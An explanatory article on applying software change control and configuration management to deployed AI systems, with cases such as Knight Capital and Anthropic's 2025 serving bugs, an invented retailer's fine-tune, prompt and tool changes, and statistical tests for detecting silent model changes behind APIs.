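# Change control for deployed AI systems: reviewing fine-tunes, system-prompt edits and new tools after release

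## Change control in software, and the parts of a deployed AI system

Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to describe, assess, approve or refuse, test and record a proposed change to a system it has already approved. It is part of configuration management, the discipline of knowing which versions of which parts make up a system at any given time. Engineers applied this discipline to hardware before software. NASA's *Software Configuration Management Guidebook* (1995) argued that software needs stricter configuration management because software is much easier to change, and that unmanaged change is quite possibly the largest single reason projects run late and over budget.

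AI systems also change after release. The company that runs one may train the model further, reword its instructions or connect it to a new tool, and each change alters something already tested and accepted. Software change control is the obvious method to borrow, but it assumes that a system consists of separate parts with known connections, which may not be true of a trained model.

### The four functions

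Configuration management has four functions: identification, change control, status accounting and audit.

Identification means choosing which parts of a system to control, called configuration items, and giving each one a name, a version and a description. In NASA's example, a spacecraft's flight software is labelled FS, its executive program is FS-EX, and the subroutines inside that program are FS-EX-001, FS-EX-002 and so on, so each label shows which larger piece a part belongs to. How finely to divide a system is a matter of judgement. NASA suggests a separate item for any piece that a team can design, build and test independently, that affects safety, or that will probably change a lot once in use. *Software Configuration Management*, a chapter of SWEBOK, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering, notes that more items give managers a closer view of the project but also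 a longer list to maintain. The approved set of versions of all the items is the baseline, and reviewers judge every later change against it.

Change control, one of the four functions, is the work of evaluating proposed changes to those items, deciding on them and carrying out the approved ones. The programmers of the space shuttle's flight software applied it about as strictly as anyone has. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) reports that they changed no code until a specification had set out the change. An upgrade to let the shuttle navigate by satellite involved 6,366 lines of code, 1.5 per cent of the program, and its specifications ran to 2,500 pages.

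Status accounting means recording what each version contains and how far each proposed change has progressed. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports that the records for every change to the shuttle software included the change itself, the lines of code it affected, the reasons for it, and the date and time. The records on faults also showed how long a fault had existed and why nobody had caught it earlier. They were kept partly to help find similar faults. According to Fishman, when a rounding error stopped the shuttle's robot arm in a version made for crew training, the programmers looked for the same kind of calculation elsewhere and found eight cases. Seven were harmless, but the eighth was in the routine that pointed the main antenna and could have cut off contact with the ground.

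Audit, which NASA calls authentication, is the check that the system as built contains the approved items and that those items meet their requirements. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lacked an effective audit in the summer of 2012, when it installed new code on the eight servers that routed its orders to the market. One technician failed to copy the code to one server, and no second technician reviewed the work, according to an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, quoted in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*. That server still held an old function, long out of use and by then defective, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and the firm lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC (2013), which fined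 the firm. Comparing all eight servers with the approved version would have revealed the missing code before trading began. Knight Capital did review its controls, but the SEC found that the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and paid too little attention to how the router itself might malfunction.

### The life of a change request

Suppose an engineer wants to alter the subroutine FS-EX-001. The request is imaginary, but the steps are the ones NASA lays down.

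The person proposing a change first fills in a change request, which states the change's purpose, scope and expected effects, and explains how to reverse it if it goes wrong. A configuration management officer checks that the request is clear and complete, and returns it if something is missing. Otherwise, the officer numbers it, enters it in a tracking database and gives it a provisional class, which determines who must approve it.

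Next, before the change is approved, software engineers do an impact analysis to work out what else it will affect. They write down which items and documents would have to change along with FS-EX-001 and how much work that would take. They also consider the consequences for safety, reliability, cost and schedule, and for every other item that exchanges data with this one. SWEBOK recommends recording the relationships between items as they arise, such as one item depending on another or deriving from it, so that an analyst can look up what a change might disturb. The analysis will probably miss any dependency that wasn't recorded.

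The change control board, the group with authority to approve, refuse or defer changes to the baseline, receives the request and the analysis together. It weighs the benefit against the cost. It may send the request back with questions, and if it refuses, the engineer gets its reasons in writing.

Once the board approves, a developer checks out the official copy of FS-EX-001 from a controlled library, makes the change, tests it and updates the documentation. Testers then verify the whole item or the whole system, running both old and new tests to find regressions, which are things the old version did correctly and the new one does not. The new version enters the library only with evidence that it passed. NASA usually groups several changes into one release, and the old baseline plus the approved changes becomes the new baseline. A careful organisation also keeps the old baseline. The U.S.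 Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025) requires that at least one earlier baseline be kept for rollback (returning to a previous baseline) for all but the department's lowest-risk systems.

### Who decides, and how far up a request goes

Sending every request to a full board would be slow, so most organisations match the level of review to the scope of the change. The Rational Unified Process, a method for running software projects that Rational Software developed in the 1990s, has a simple version of this rule. Under its guidance in *Establish Change Control Process*, a team leader often reviews and approves requests from their own staff. A request that goes beyond the team's responsibilities moves up a level, and a change that spans several development teams goes to the board.

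NASA instead decides who can approve a change by which part of the product's structure it affects. The managers of a single configuration item may approve a change to its internal design. Project management must approve a change to how items connect or which item does what. Only the customer can normally approve a change to the whole system's requirements, outside connections, total cost or delivery date. The U.S. Department of Education uses a list of major changes that call for an independent risk assessment. These include connecting to another system, adding or removing personal information, and changing what the system is for.

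These rules all use visible signs, such as the number of teams or the crossing of an interface, to estimate something harder to see: how far the effects of a change will spread. This is reasonable in conventional software because engineers draw the boundaries between teams and between items partly to contain those effects. The estimate fails when two pieces of code affect each other through an undocumented route, such as Knight Capital's reused flag.

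Change control boards differ in who sits on them and how they decide. The Rational Unified Process calls for members with authority among their peers, drawn from the users, developers, testers and project management, with a chair from the project management office. The board tries to reach consensus, and the chair decides alone only when that fails. *Manage Change Requests*, part of the Rational Unified Process, allows one person, such as the project manager or software architect, to be the whole board on a small project. NASA's chair is a senior manager who can authorise spending and who usually decides alone after hearing the other members. The U.S. Department of Education requires security and privacy representatives for its higher-risk systems, and its board must meet at least monthly unless the board's own procedures set another interval. People disagree about whether boards reduce failures.

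Organisations that run computer services, as opposed to building software for a customer, usually sort changes into standard, normal and emergency. The current definitions in the IRS's *Change Management Policy* (2026), the US tax agency's rules for its own computer systems, are typical:

- A standard change is low in risk and follows a procedure that the organisation has approved in advance. Reed College gives monthly security patching as an example; nobody there has to approve each month's patches separately.
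- A normal change goes through assessment and authorisation before anyone makes it. At Reed that covers system upgrades and new features, which need a review by the full board.
- An emergency change repairs a serious failure or heads one off, and its approval is faster. Staff at the IRS may file the request and finish the assessment afterwards, but a review of what happened must follow.

Metro State's *Change Management*, a university's guide for its own staff, explains that a "standard" change is one whose procedure has already been documented and approved, not simply an ordinary change. The guide also treats a high number of emergency changes as a sign of poor change management, which makes sense because the emergency path is the easiest way to bypass the board. For all three types of change, the IRS also requires that no single person control a request from beginning to end. Staff may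 depart from strict separation of duties only in an emergency, and they must document and justify doing so.

### What a deployed AI system consists of

Most AI agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. The rest is called scaffolding, and it includes the prompts, tools, memory, retrieval and settings around the model, and the code that joins them. Some parts of an agent are text, some are code, and some are numbers that nobody can read.

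The weights are the part of the system that engineers cannot read. They are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds to an input, and a large model has billions of them. An engineer who has the file still cannot tell by looking at the weights which answers depend on which numbers. Researchers who study the insides of models can, with considerable effort, trace some behaviours to patterns in the weights, but they are still far from reading them as a programmer reads code.

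A fine-tune is further training that alters the weights of an existing model, usually on a fairly small set of examples of what the operator wants. A full fine-tune may shift every weight. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Models keep most of their weights in large tables, or matrices. Take one such matrix, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so that the model now computes with

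W + BA

in place of W (in practice with a fixed scaling factor on BA). Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in A and B, about 0.4 per cent of the size of W. The resulting file is small, and if the operator has kept it separate, removing it brings back the original model exactly. It would be a mistake to infer that the effect is small too. The product BA is itself a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, and adding it can shift every entry of W.

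The system prompt is text that holds the operator's standing instructions and is placed before the user's input. In most systems it is ordinary prose that anyone in the company could read and edit. Memory is usually text too, made up of notes from earlier conversations that the software gives the model in later ones. In many agents the model writes these notes itself, so memory changes during normal use without anyone filing a change request.

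Tools are functions that the model can call, for example to look up an order or send an email. The model writes a call in a fixed format, the surrounding software runs it, and the result is returned to the model as text. A tool is mostly code, but it also has a written description that the model uses to decide when to call it, and permissions that limit what it can access or change. Retrieval searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. It combines text documents, search code, and an index that often consists of long lists of numbers about as hard to interpret as the model's weights.

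Settings are also mostly numbers, but people can understand what each one does. The temperature setting, for instance, controls how random the choice of each next piece of text is, and another setting caps the length of a reply. The last part is the serving software, the code that loads the weights onto the chips, feeds in users' messages and returns the answers.

### An invented retailer and its three change requests

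This example uses an invented retailer that sells clothes and household goods online and has an AI agent that answers customers by chat. The agent uses an outside developer's model, with a LoRA fine-tune that the retailer trained on its own past conversations. It also has a two-page system prompt, retrieval over the shop's help pages, a memory of each customer's earlier chats, and a tool that looks up orders. The agent can explain how refunds work but can't issue them, so it hands customers who need one to a member of staff. The retailer has tested this version and approved it as the baseline. Three change requests then arrive in the same week.

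**Request A** comes from the customer-support team, which maintains the system prompt. Customers complain that the agent's replies are too long, so the team wants to add one line telling it to limit every answer to three sentences.

**Request B** comes from the machine-learning team. The retailer is cutting its return period from 60 days to 30, and the team proposes a new fine-tune on example conversations that apply the revised policy. The team intends to change only the answers about returns.

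**Request C** comes from the payments team, working with the other two. It would give the agent a second tool, which issues refunds directly to the customer's card.

Under the Rational Unified Process rule, the support team's leader could approve A the same afternoon. B also stays within one team, so the machine-learning lead could approve it. Only C spans several teams and has to wait for the board. This ordering depends on who owns the files, which doesn't show how many of the agent's conversations a change will reach. The line in request A will be in the model's context in every conversation, including those about allergies, faulty heaters and missing parcels, and the fine-tune in request B will alter weights that the model uses for all of them.

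## Recording exactly what is deployed: configuration items and baselines

A list of files and their versions nearly specifies what a conventional program does. The list for an AI agent has to be longer because the agent's answers also depend on settings, documents and often someone else's computers. Some of these can change without anyone at the company editing anything.

### Items that are easy to miss

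People overlook several settings that affect how a model picks its words. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the serving software draws one of them. Temperature affects this draw, as do two settings that shorten the list of candidates. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. If an engineer leaves a setting blank, the supplier's default applies, and that default belongs in the baseline even though it appears in none of the company's own files. The default reasoning effort, which governs how much working a model does before it answers, belongs there too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about a programming tool partly to a change in that default.

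A tool needs separate entries for its code and its written description, because someone can reword the description without changing the code's version number. Another department usually manages the documents used for retrieval, so a copywriter who corrects a help page changes the agent's input, perhaps without knowing the agent exists.

A company can't freeze a model's memory, but it can set fixed rules for what the model may write down, how long the notes last and whose notes it can see. It can also keep the notes it used in testing, so that a later test starts with the same notes.

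Request routing determines which server, and sometimes which model, handles a message. Some services send simple questions to a cheaper model, so their baseline has to include every model in use and the rule for choosing between them.

Numerical precision is the number of bits the hardware uses for each number. A common 16-bit format, bf16, keeps only two or three significant digits. Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 20.03 and 20.05. In 32-bit arithmetic the second scores higher. In bf16 the nearest available values are 20 and 20.125, so both scores round to 20 and the tokens tie. One different token can change the rest of an answer, because each later token depends on the ones before it. Suppliers also quantise models, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save money.

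The baseline for the invented retailer's agent might look like this example, in which every version and number is made up. The supplier runs the model on its own servers, with the retailer's fine-tune loaded on top.

| Item | Approved version | What could change it without a change request |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | supplier's version dated 10 March 2026 | the supplier withdraws it |
| Fine-tune | LoRA file 4, with its hash | someone overwrites the file |
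| System prompt | version 17 | an edit made directly on the live system |
| Order-lookup tool | code 2.3, description 5, read-only access | a new field in the order database |
| Help pages and search index | copy of 1 June 2026, four passages per question | a copywriter's correction |
| Memory | writing rules 2, notes kept for 90 days | new notes after every chat |
| Settings | temperature 0.3, top-p 0.99, medium reasoning effort, 400-token limit | a new default, for any value left blank |
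| Request routing | one model for all chats | the supplier's load balancing |
| Serving software and precision | not disclosed | any update by the supplier |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one number in the file will almost certainly produce a different hash. Comparing hashes is an easy way to confirm that a live file is the approved one. This doesn't help with the serving software in the last row of the table. The retailer can record that it doesn't know what software it depends on there, but it can't audit that software.

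A complete list of configuration items would determine the probabilities of the possible replies, but not which reply a particular customer gets, because the software draws tokens at random. Checking whether a baseline still holds therefore means comparing many replies from the current system with many from the baseline.

### How a change spreads from item to item

To analyse the impact of a change, reviewers also need to know which items depend on which. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes a way to record these dependencies for AI agents built with any software framework.

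Every item in ACM has a type (such as prompt, tool, model, agent or policy), a permanent identity and a series of revisions. Revisions are immutable, so "system prompt, version 17" always means the same text. Any change produces a new revision with its own identifier and hash. A baseline is a fixed set of exact revisions. ACM keeps a separate record of what happens in operation. Each run of the agent is linked to the revisions it used but cannot alter them.

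Links between items also have types and directions, and a link's type determines which of four policies applies when a change reaches it. A blocking policy passes the impact to the dependent item, which may lose its clearance for use until someone reassesses it. A warning policy also passes the impact on, but only flags the item for attention. The other two policies, "informational" and "none", record the dependency but pass nothing on.

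To work out how far a change spreads, the software marks the changed item "local" and every other item "none". It then follows the links and marks each item that depends on a marked one "propagated", repeating this until a full pass changes nothing. In symbols, let ι be the list of marks and F the effect of one pass over the links. The software computes F(ι), then F(F(ι)) and so on, until it reaches a list ι* for which

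F(ι*) = ι*

Mathematicians call ι* a fixed point. The process always stops, because marks can only rise and there are finitely many items, and the order in which the software visits the links doesn't affect the result. A mark means that someone should reassess the item before relying on it, not that the item has failed.

In request B, the invented retailer's new fine-tune for a 30-day return period is marked "local". The agent depends on the fine-tune, so it becomes "propagated" on the first pass. The chat service depends on the agent and becomes "propagated" on the second, and the third pass changes nothing. The help pages stay at "none" because they don't depend on the fine-tune, but they still give 60 days as the return period, and the agent will keep retrieving them after it has been trained to say 30. To catch this, the retailer would have to list the returns policy itself as an item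 and link it to everything that repeats it. Even then, the links would not cover notes in individual customers' memories that mention 60 days, because ACM classes those as records of operation, not configuration.

Quessadda-Vial wrote a working version of ACM and tested it with three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK). Two of the 27 test scenarios exposed mismatches between the rules and the program, so she refined the rules. The program then produced the expected outcome in all 27 scenarios on each framework. She also measured how far nine changes, three on each framework, spread through a system with 11 items and 13 links. Local and intermediate changes reached two items, a change of model reached five, and five repeats of each case gave identical results. By her count, this left reviewers with 62 to 85 per cent fewer items to inspect, but she didn't measure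 how much time it would save them.

A separate comparison used a system with 13 items and 18 links. Checking only direct dependents found six of the nine affected items, and following the links to the end found all nine. Quessadda-Vial built the system to contain an indirect dependency, so the comparison is evidence that a one-step check can miss affected items, but not of how often it does.

The evaluation has other limits, several of which she acknowledges. The same study produced the rules, the scenarios and the expected outcomes, so the tests mainly confirm that the program follows its own rules. The tests included no large industrial system and no system in long-running use, and ACM doesn't yet cover the management of long-term memory. A more serious gap for AI systems is that the evaluation never compared a model's answers before and after a change. ACM treats an item as affected if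 it can be reached along recorded links. In the retailer's case, the links run from the fine-tune to the agent, which is a single item, so they don't show which of the agent's answers will change.

### The same weights, different answers

In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems changed its models' answers while the weights stayed the same. Users had also complained in April 2024 that the Claude 3 models had got worse since their launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied then that the model file "never changes and is immutable once loaded", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Clinton wrote that every server ran the same software and the temperature hadn't changed, so he couldn't see where drift might come from. He may well have been right at the time.

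Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. The earliest, a routing bug, began on 5 August 2025, when the service started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers, and more requests went to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server would probably reach it again with the next message. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to a wrong server. The bug affected a much smaller share of Sonnet 4 requests made through other companies,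 peaking at 0.18 per cent on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI.

The output-corruption bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

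The token-selection bug came from a mismatch in numerical precision. The models calculated probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's processors work in 32 bits, and the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Different steps could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token dropped out of consideration altogether. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. They removed it on 26 August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top k tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Nobody had recorded that the system depended on the workaround in this way.

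The fault appeared or disappeared depending on conditions unrelated to the prompt, such as which operations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were on. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault there. The repair changed the baseline again, because Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the top k tokens and moved more operations to 32 bits. The company told users they might benefit from adjusting their top-p settings.

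Anthropic started investigating only in the first week of September, about four weeks after the routing bug began, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). In the log, the company thanks users for detailed reports that helped to isolate the faults. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The symptoms also varied between models and between the three kinds of chip that Anthropic uses, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

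Anthropic also had no clear way to connect public complaints with recent changes to its infrastructure. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change. A dated log of changes, like the one the shuttle programmers kept, helps here only if people treat load balancing as a change to the product.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters before new code goes out. In a Hacker News comment quoted by InfoQ, Mike Hearn was struck that the company seemed to lack unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) and was relying on still more evaluations. His criticism is fair for token selection, since a program can easily check whether a method for finding the most probable tokens really finds them. But a unit test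 runs the function on its own, so it could miss a fault that depends on the surrounding operations.

### When the supplier can alter the baseline

Anthropic's customers had changed nothing and had requested the same model name throughout. Anyone who rents a model through an API, the interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's, is in the same position.

The usual precaution is version pinning, where the customer requests a dated version of the model instead of a general name that the supplier can point at whatever version is current. Pinning prevents unannounced model upgrades, but it doesn't prevent changes to the serving software.

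In one of the best-known studies of the problem, published in 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Customers who asked simply for "GPT-4" received first one version and then the other. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the study's finding that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent in three months. Critics objected that this was partly a matter of formatting. The June version tended to put markers around its code so that a chat window would display it properly, and a test that runs the whole reply as a program fails on the markers even when the code between them is correct. The figure is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. It is better evidence that a change of version under the same name can break a customer's software, because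 any business software that ran the replies directly would have failed in the same way.

Pinning also works only for a limited time, because suppliers retire old versions. A retirement is in effect a change request that the customer's board can't refuse and must handle by a deadline. The invented retailer trained the matrices B and A in its LoRA file to adjust one particular W. A new base model has a different W, perhaps of a different size, so the retailer would have to retrain its fine-tune and repeat every test. It also couldn't return to the old baseline, because the supplier would no longer offer the model listed in it. A company that runs open weights (weights that a developer has published for download) can keep the file as long as it likes, but it must maintain the serving software itself.

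### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A customer who can't inspect a supplier's servers can still compare the API's answers with those from a trusted source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The tester chooses a set of prompts and collects several answers to each from both sources. The trusted source can be the published weights if the model is open, but for a closed model it has to be something like the same API at an earlier date.

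The tester then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts k, the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test combines three averages:

distance = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q)

Suppose two answers from P share 12 tokens on average, and so do two answers from Q. If an answer from P and an answer from Q also share 12, the distance between the sources, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and the test finds no difference. If they share only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether chance could produce a distance that large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart.

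Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per prompt, and set the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for models they had quantised or watermarked (watermarking adds a hidden pattern that identifies text as machine-made). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a change that a supplier might well make. It also detected a fine-tune on computer code more than half the time, even though every prompt came from Wikipedia. They concluded that it is hard to confine the effects of a full fine-tune to one kind of input.

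"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses where providers offer a model) for four of Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released, when a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce only one or two. Some were further from the original than a different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so a small company could afford to run one every week. An audit can show only that something has changed, not whether the answers have become worse or which row of the baseline is responsible.

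A fault that affects only some requests is harder to find. In a test with 250 answers, Anthropic's routing bug would have affected about two in early August and about 40 in its worst hour. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) deals with a deliberate version, in which a dishonest supplier substitutes another model on a random share of requests. The auditor uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so the supplier can't recognise the test and treat it differently. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor scores all of them by how highly the trusted copy ranks their tokens, and notes where the API's answer falls among the 100. If the API is serving the right model, every position is equally likely. The method requires a copy of the weights, so customers of closed models can't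 use it.

*DiFR* (2025) points out that both tests check only whether the answers fit the expected probabilities. For a stricter check, the supplier would have to use an agreed seed, the number that determines the random draws. An auditor with the weights could then repeat the draws on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers token by token.

### Contracts, grouped tests and gates

A statistical difference may or may not matter to a particular business. A new version might answer better about allergies and worse about refunds. Chishti and colleagues propose that customers define what an acceptable model does. Their method starts with a production contract, a list of requirements with measurable thresholds. The customer groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause, runs each prompt several times and scores each group separately, so that an improvement in one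 group doesn't obscure a decline in another. A compatibility gate then compares the scores with the contract, and any shortfall holds up the new version until someone reviews it. In their example of a programming assistant, the gate requires that more than 95 per cent of the database code pass its tests, that every structured output have the correct format, and that no code violate the security rules.

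Their trial was very small. They wrote 25 prompts in three groups (login functions, data validation and structured output) and entered them by hand into the web interface for seven Claude models, with three to five runs of each prompt. The login and database code stayed stable across models, but tasks involving JSON, a standard format for structured data, went wrong in several ways. Some models returned empty results, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. This gives some support to scoring each group of prompts separately. But nearly all the comparisons were between models with different names, so they concern upgrades a customer would know about.

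Only one observation bears on silent changes. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues take this as a sign that the infrastructure had changed, but random variation seems at least as likely. A model that gets a function right only 80 per cent of the time will still pass five runs in a row about one time in three, so a clean result on the first day is weak evidence that the model was reliable then. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and have no measure of how much of a model's behaviour such a set of prompts covers.

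A gate works best when the customer chooses when the model changes, for example by moving from one pinned version to the next. If a supplier alters a model without notice, users meet the new behaviour before the tests next run, so the gate can only detect the change afterwards. The customer can then adapt its prompts, change its workflow or switch to a fallback, but it will be partly guessing at the cause. Chishti and colleagues have the test suite record the model's name and the time, as in "gpt-4-turbo" at 10:00 on 26 January 2026. That entry shows when the test ran but doesn't identify the weights, safety rules or serving software that produced the answers, and suppliers rarely publish identifiers that would.

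## What review by diff assumes

A company that keeps every version of every item can produce a diff, a line-by-line listing of what differs between two versions of a file. Much of the review of conventional software consists of reading diffs. If a change alters four lines of the subroutine FS-EX-001, a reviewer who understands those lines and finds no fault in them will usually approve it after some tests, without rereading the rest of the program. That is reasonable only if five premises hold:

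1. A reviewer can read the diff, and so can predict from the text what the new version will do.
2. Effects stay within the parts that depend on what changed, so the reviewer can leave the other parts alone.
3. The same input gives the same output, so a test that passes once will pass again.
4. Changes that are safe singly are safe together, so the board can decide each request separately.
5. Undoing the change restores the earlier state, so the board can approve a change despite some remaining doubt.

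The premises support one another. Understanding a four-line change is of little use if its effects could appear anywhere, and the main reason to expect two safe changes to be safe together is that they affect unrelated parts of the system.

### Weights, prompt text and tools

In request B, the invented retailer wants to replace one LoRA file with another. A program could list the differences, but the list would contain 65,536 pairs of numbers for each matrix of the size described earlier, and nobody could tell from it that the return period had changed from 60 days to 30. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that such differences are "not generally interpretable". The change can also affect any reply, because every customer's message passes through the altered matrices. Reversing it is easier, because the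 retailer can put the old file back. It is harder when a team has trained a second fine-tune on top of the first and wants to remove only the first. The second was fitted to weights that would no longer be there, so the team would probably have to train it again.

Request A is a one-line diff in plain English, "Limit every answer to three sentences," but its effect depends on the model's weights. A reviewer can work out what a line of code does from the rules of the programming language, but can't tell from this instruction whether the agent will drop a safety warning about a faulty heater, squeeze it into one long sentence or ignore the limit. Restoring the old prompt also doesn't remove any notes that the agent wrote to customers' memories while the new one was in use.

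The refund tool in request C is closest to conventional software. An engineer can read its code, trace what it calls and check that a refund of £20 on a given order pays out £20. But the model decides when to call the tool and how much to refund, and the tool's description is part of the model's input even when the customer only asks about sofa sizes. Removing the tool later won't recover the money it has paid out.

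In all three cases, random sampling means that the same input can produce different outputs. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, which removes the random draw but not the differences in rounding and routing that affected Anthropic's models in 2025.

| Premise | Weights | Prompt text | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer can read the diff | No | The words, but not their effect | The code; the description is like prompt text |
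| Effects stay within dependent parts | No: every input uses the weights | No: every conversation includes the prompt | Mostly for the code, not for the description |
| Same input, same output | No | No | Usually for the code, not for the model's decision to call it |
| Safe singly, safe together | Not assured | Not assured | Not assured: a tool can turn a wrong answer into a wrong payment |
| Undoing restores the earlier state | Yes, if the old file survives and no later training builds on the new one | The text, but not memories written meanwhile | The code, but not payments or emails |

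### Forty-five pairs and 1,024 combinations

Suppose the retailer's reviewers approve requests A and C separately. With the three-sentence limit alone, the agent might stop asking customers to confirm their order number, because the question uses up a sentence. That does little harm while staff check each refund. With the refund tool alone, the agent asks for confirmation before it pays. With both, it might skip the question and refund the wrong order, and neither review would have covered that case.

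The number of cases grows quickly. If n independent changes can each be present or absent, there are

n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ combinations.

Ten changes make 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Separate reviews don't cover the 1,013 combinations that contain two or more changes. If one run of the test suite takes two hours, testing every pair takes 90 hours and testing every combination takes 85 days.

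The larger figure overstates the work for a company that releases all ten changes at once, because it can test just that combination, as NASA does when it groups changes. But other combinations arise if the company releases the changes one by one or switches some on only for certain customers. Removing one faulty change from a release of ten also leaves nine that perhaps nobody has tested together. Engineers working on conventional software can dismiss most pairs of changes because the two touch nothing in common, but two changes to the same AI agent nearly always have the model in common.

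### "Changing anything changes everything"

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this problem in 2015, before large language models, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They called it the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In their example, a model makes predictions from input signals x₁ to xₙ. If the distribution of x₁ changes, retraining may alter the weights of all the other signals. Adding or removing a signal can do the same. They extended the principle to learning settings, the choice of training data and almost any other adjustment.

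A single matrix is enough to show why. Suppose W turns an input x into an output Wx, and a trainer wants to move that output by an amount u. If x has length 1, adding the matrix uxᵀ to W does exactly that. For any other input z, the new output is

(W + uxᵀ)z = Wz + u(x·z)

The number x·z measures how closely x and z point in the same direction. Suppose x represents a question about returning a coat, z represents a question about cancelling an order, and x·z is 0.6. A change meant only for returns then also changes the answer about cancelling, by 60 per cent as much. The answer about cancelling stays the same only if x and z are at right angles.

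Language models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so many concepts must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work suggesting that training which strengthens one concept also strengthens those that overlap with it. In one experiment on a small Google model, researchers took a training set that mixed secure and insecure computer code and removed the half closest to the model's "toxic" features. Misaligned outputs fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than when they removed the same number of examples at random. This is some evidence that overlap spreads the effects of training to unrelated answers, although most of the bad outputs remained.

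Real models have many layers and don't behave as neatly as a single matrix. A change to one part of a model can affect any of its answers, but a small shift in probabilities often leaves the chosen words the same, so not every answer visibly changes. Only measurement shows how large the effects are. The same applies to prompts, because a new line in the system prompt can change how the model processes every later word.

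### Ordinary software breaks the premises too

A software engineer could fairly object that none of this is new. Knight Capital's code was readable, yet a reused flag still activated a function that nobody had in mind. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, and several of the problems they list have little to do with training. One is "undeclared consumers", systems that use another system's output without its owners' knowledge, which software engineers already knew as visibility debt. A mature system's configuration can also have far more lines than its code, and any of those lines can be wrong. Some settings are safe individually but not together. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two input signals that can't both be used because the system would respond too slowly.

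The other premises also have exceptions. Concurrent programs can give different results on different runs, and some database upgrades are practically impossible to reverse. Even Anthropic's token-selection bug came from a conventional code change.

The objection is right that change control didn't work cleanly even before AI. But the method only needed the premises to be true most of the time, and engineers to be able to do something about the exceptions.

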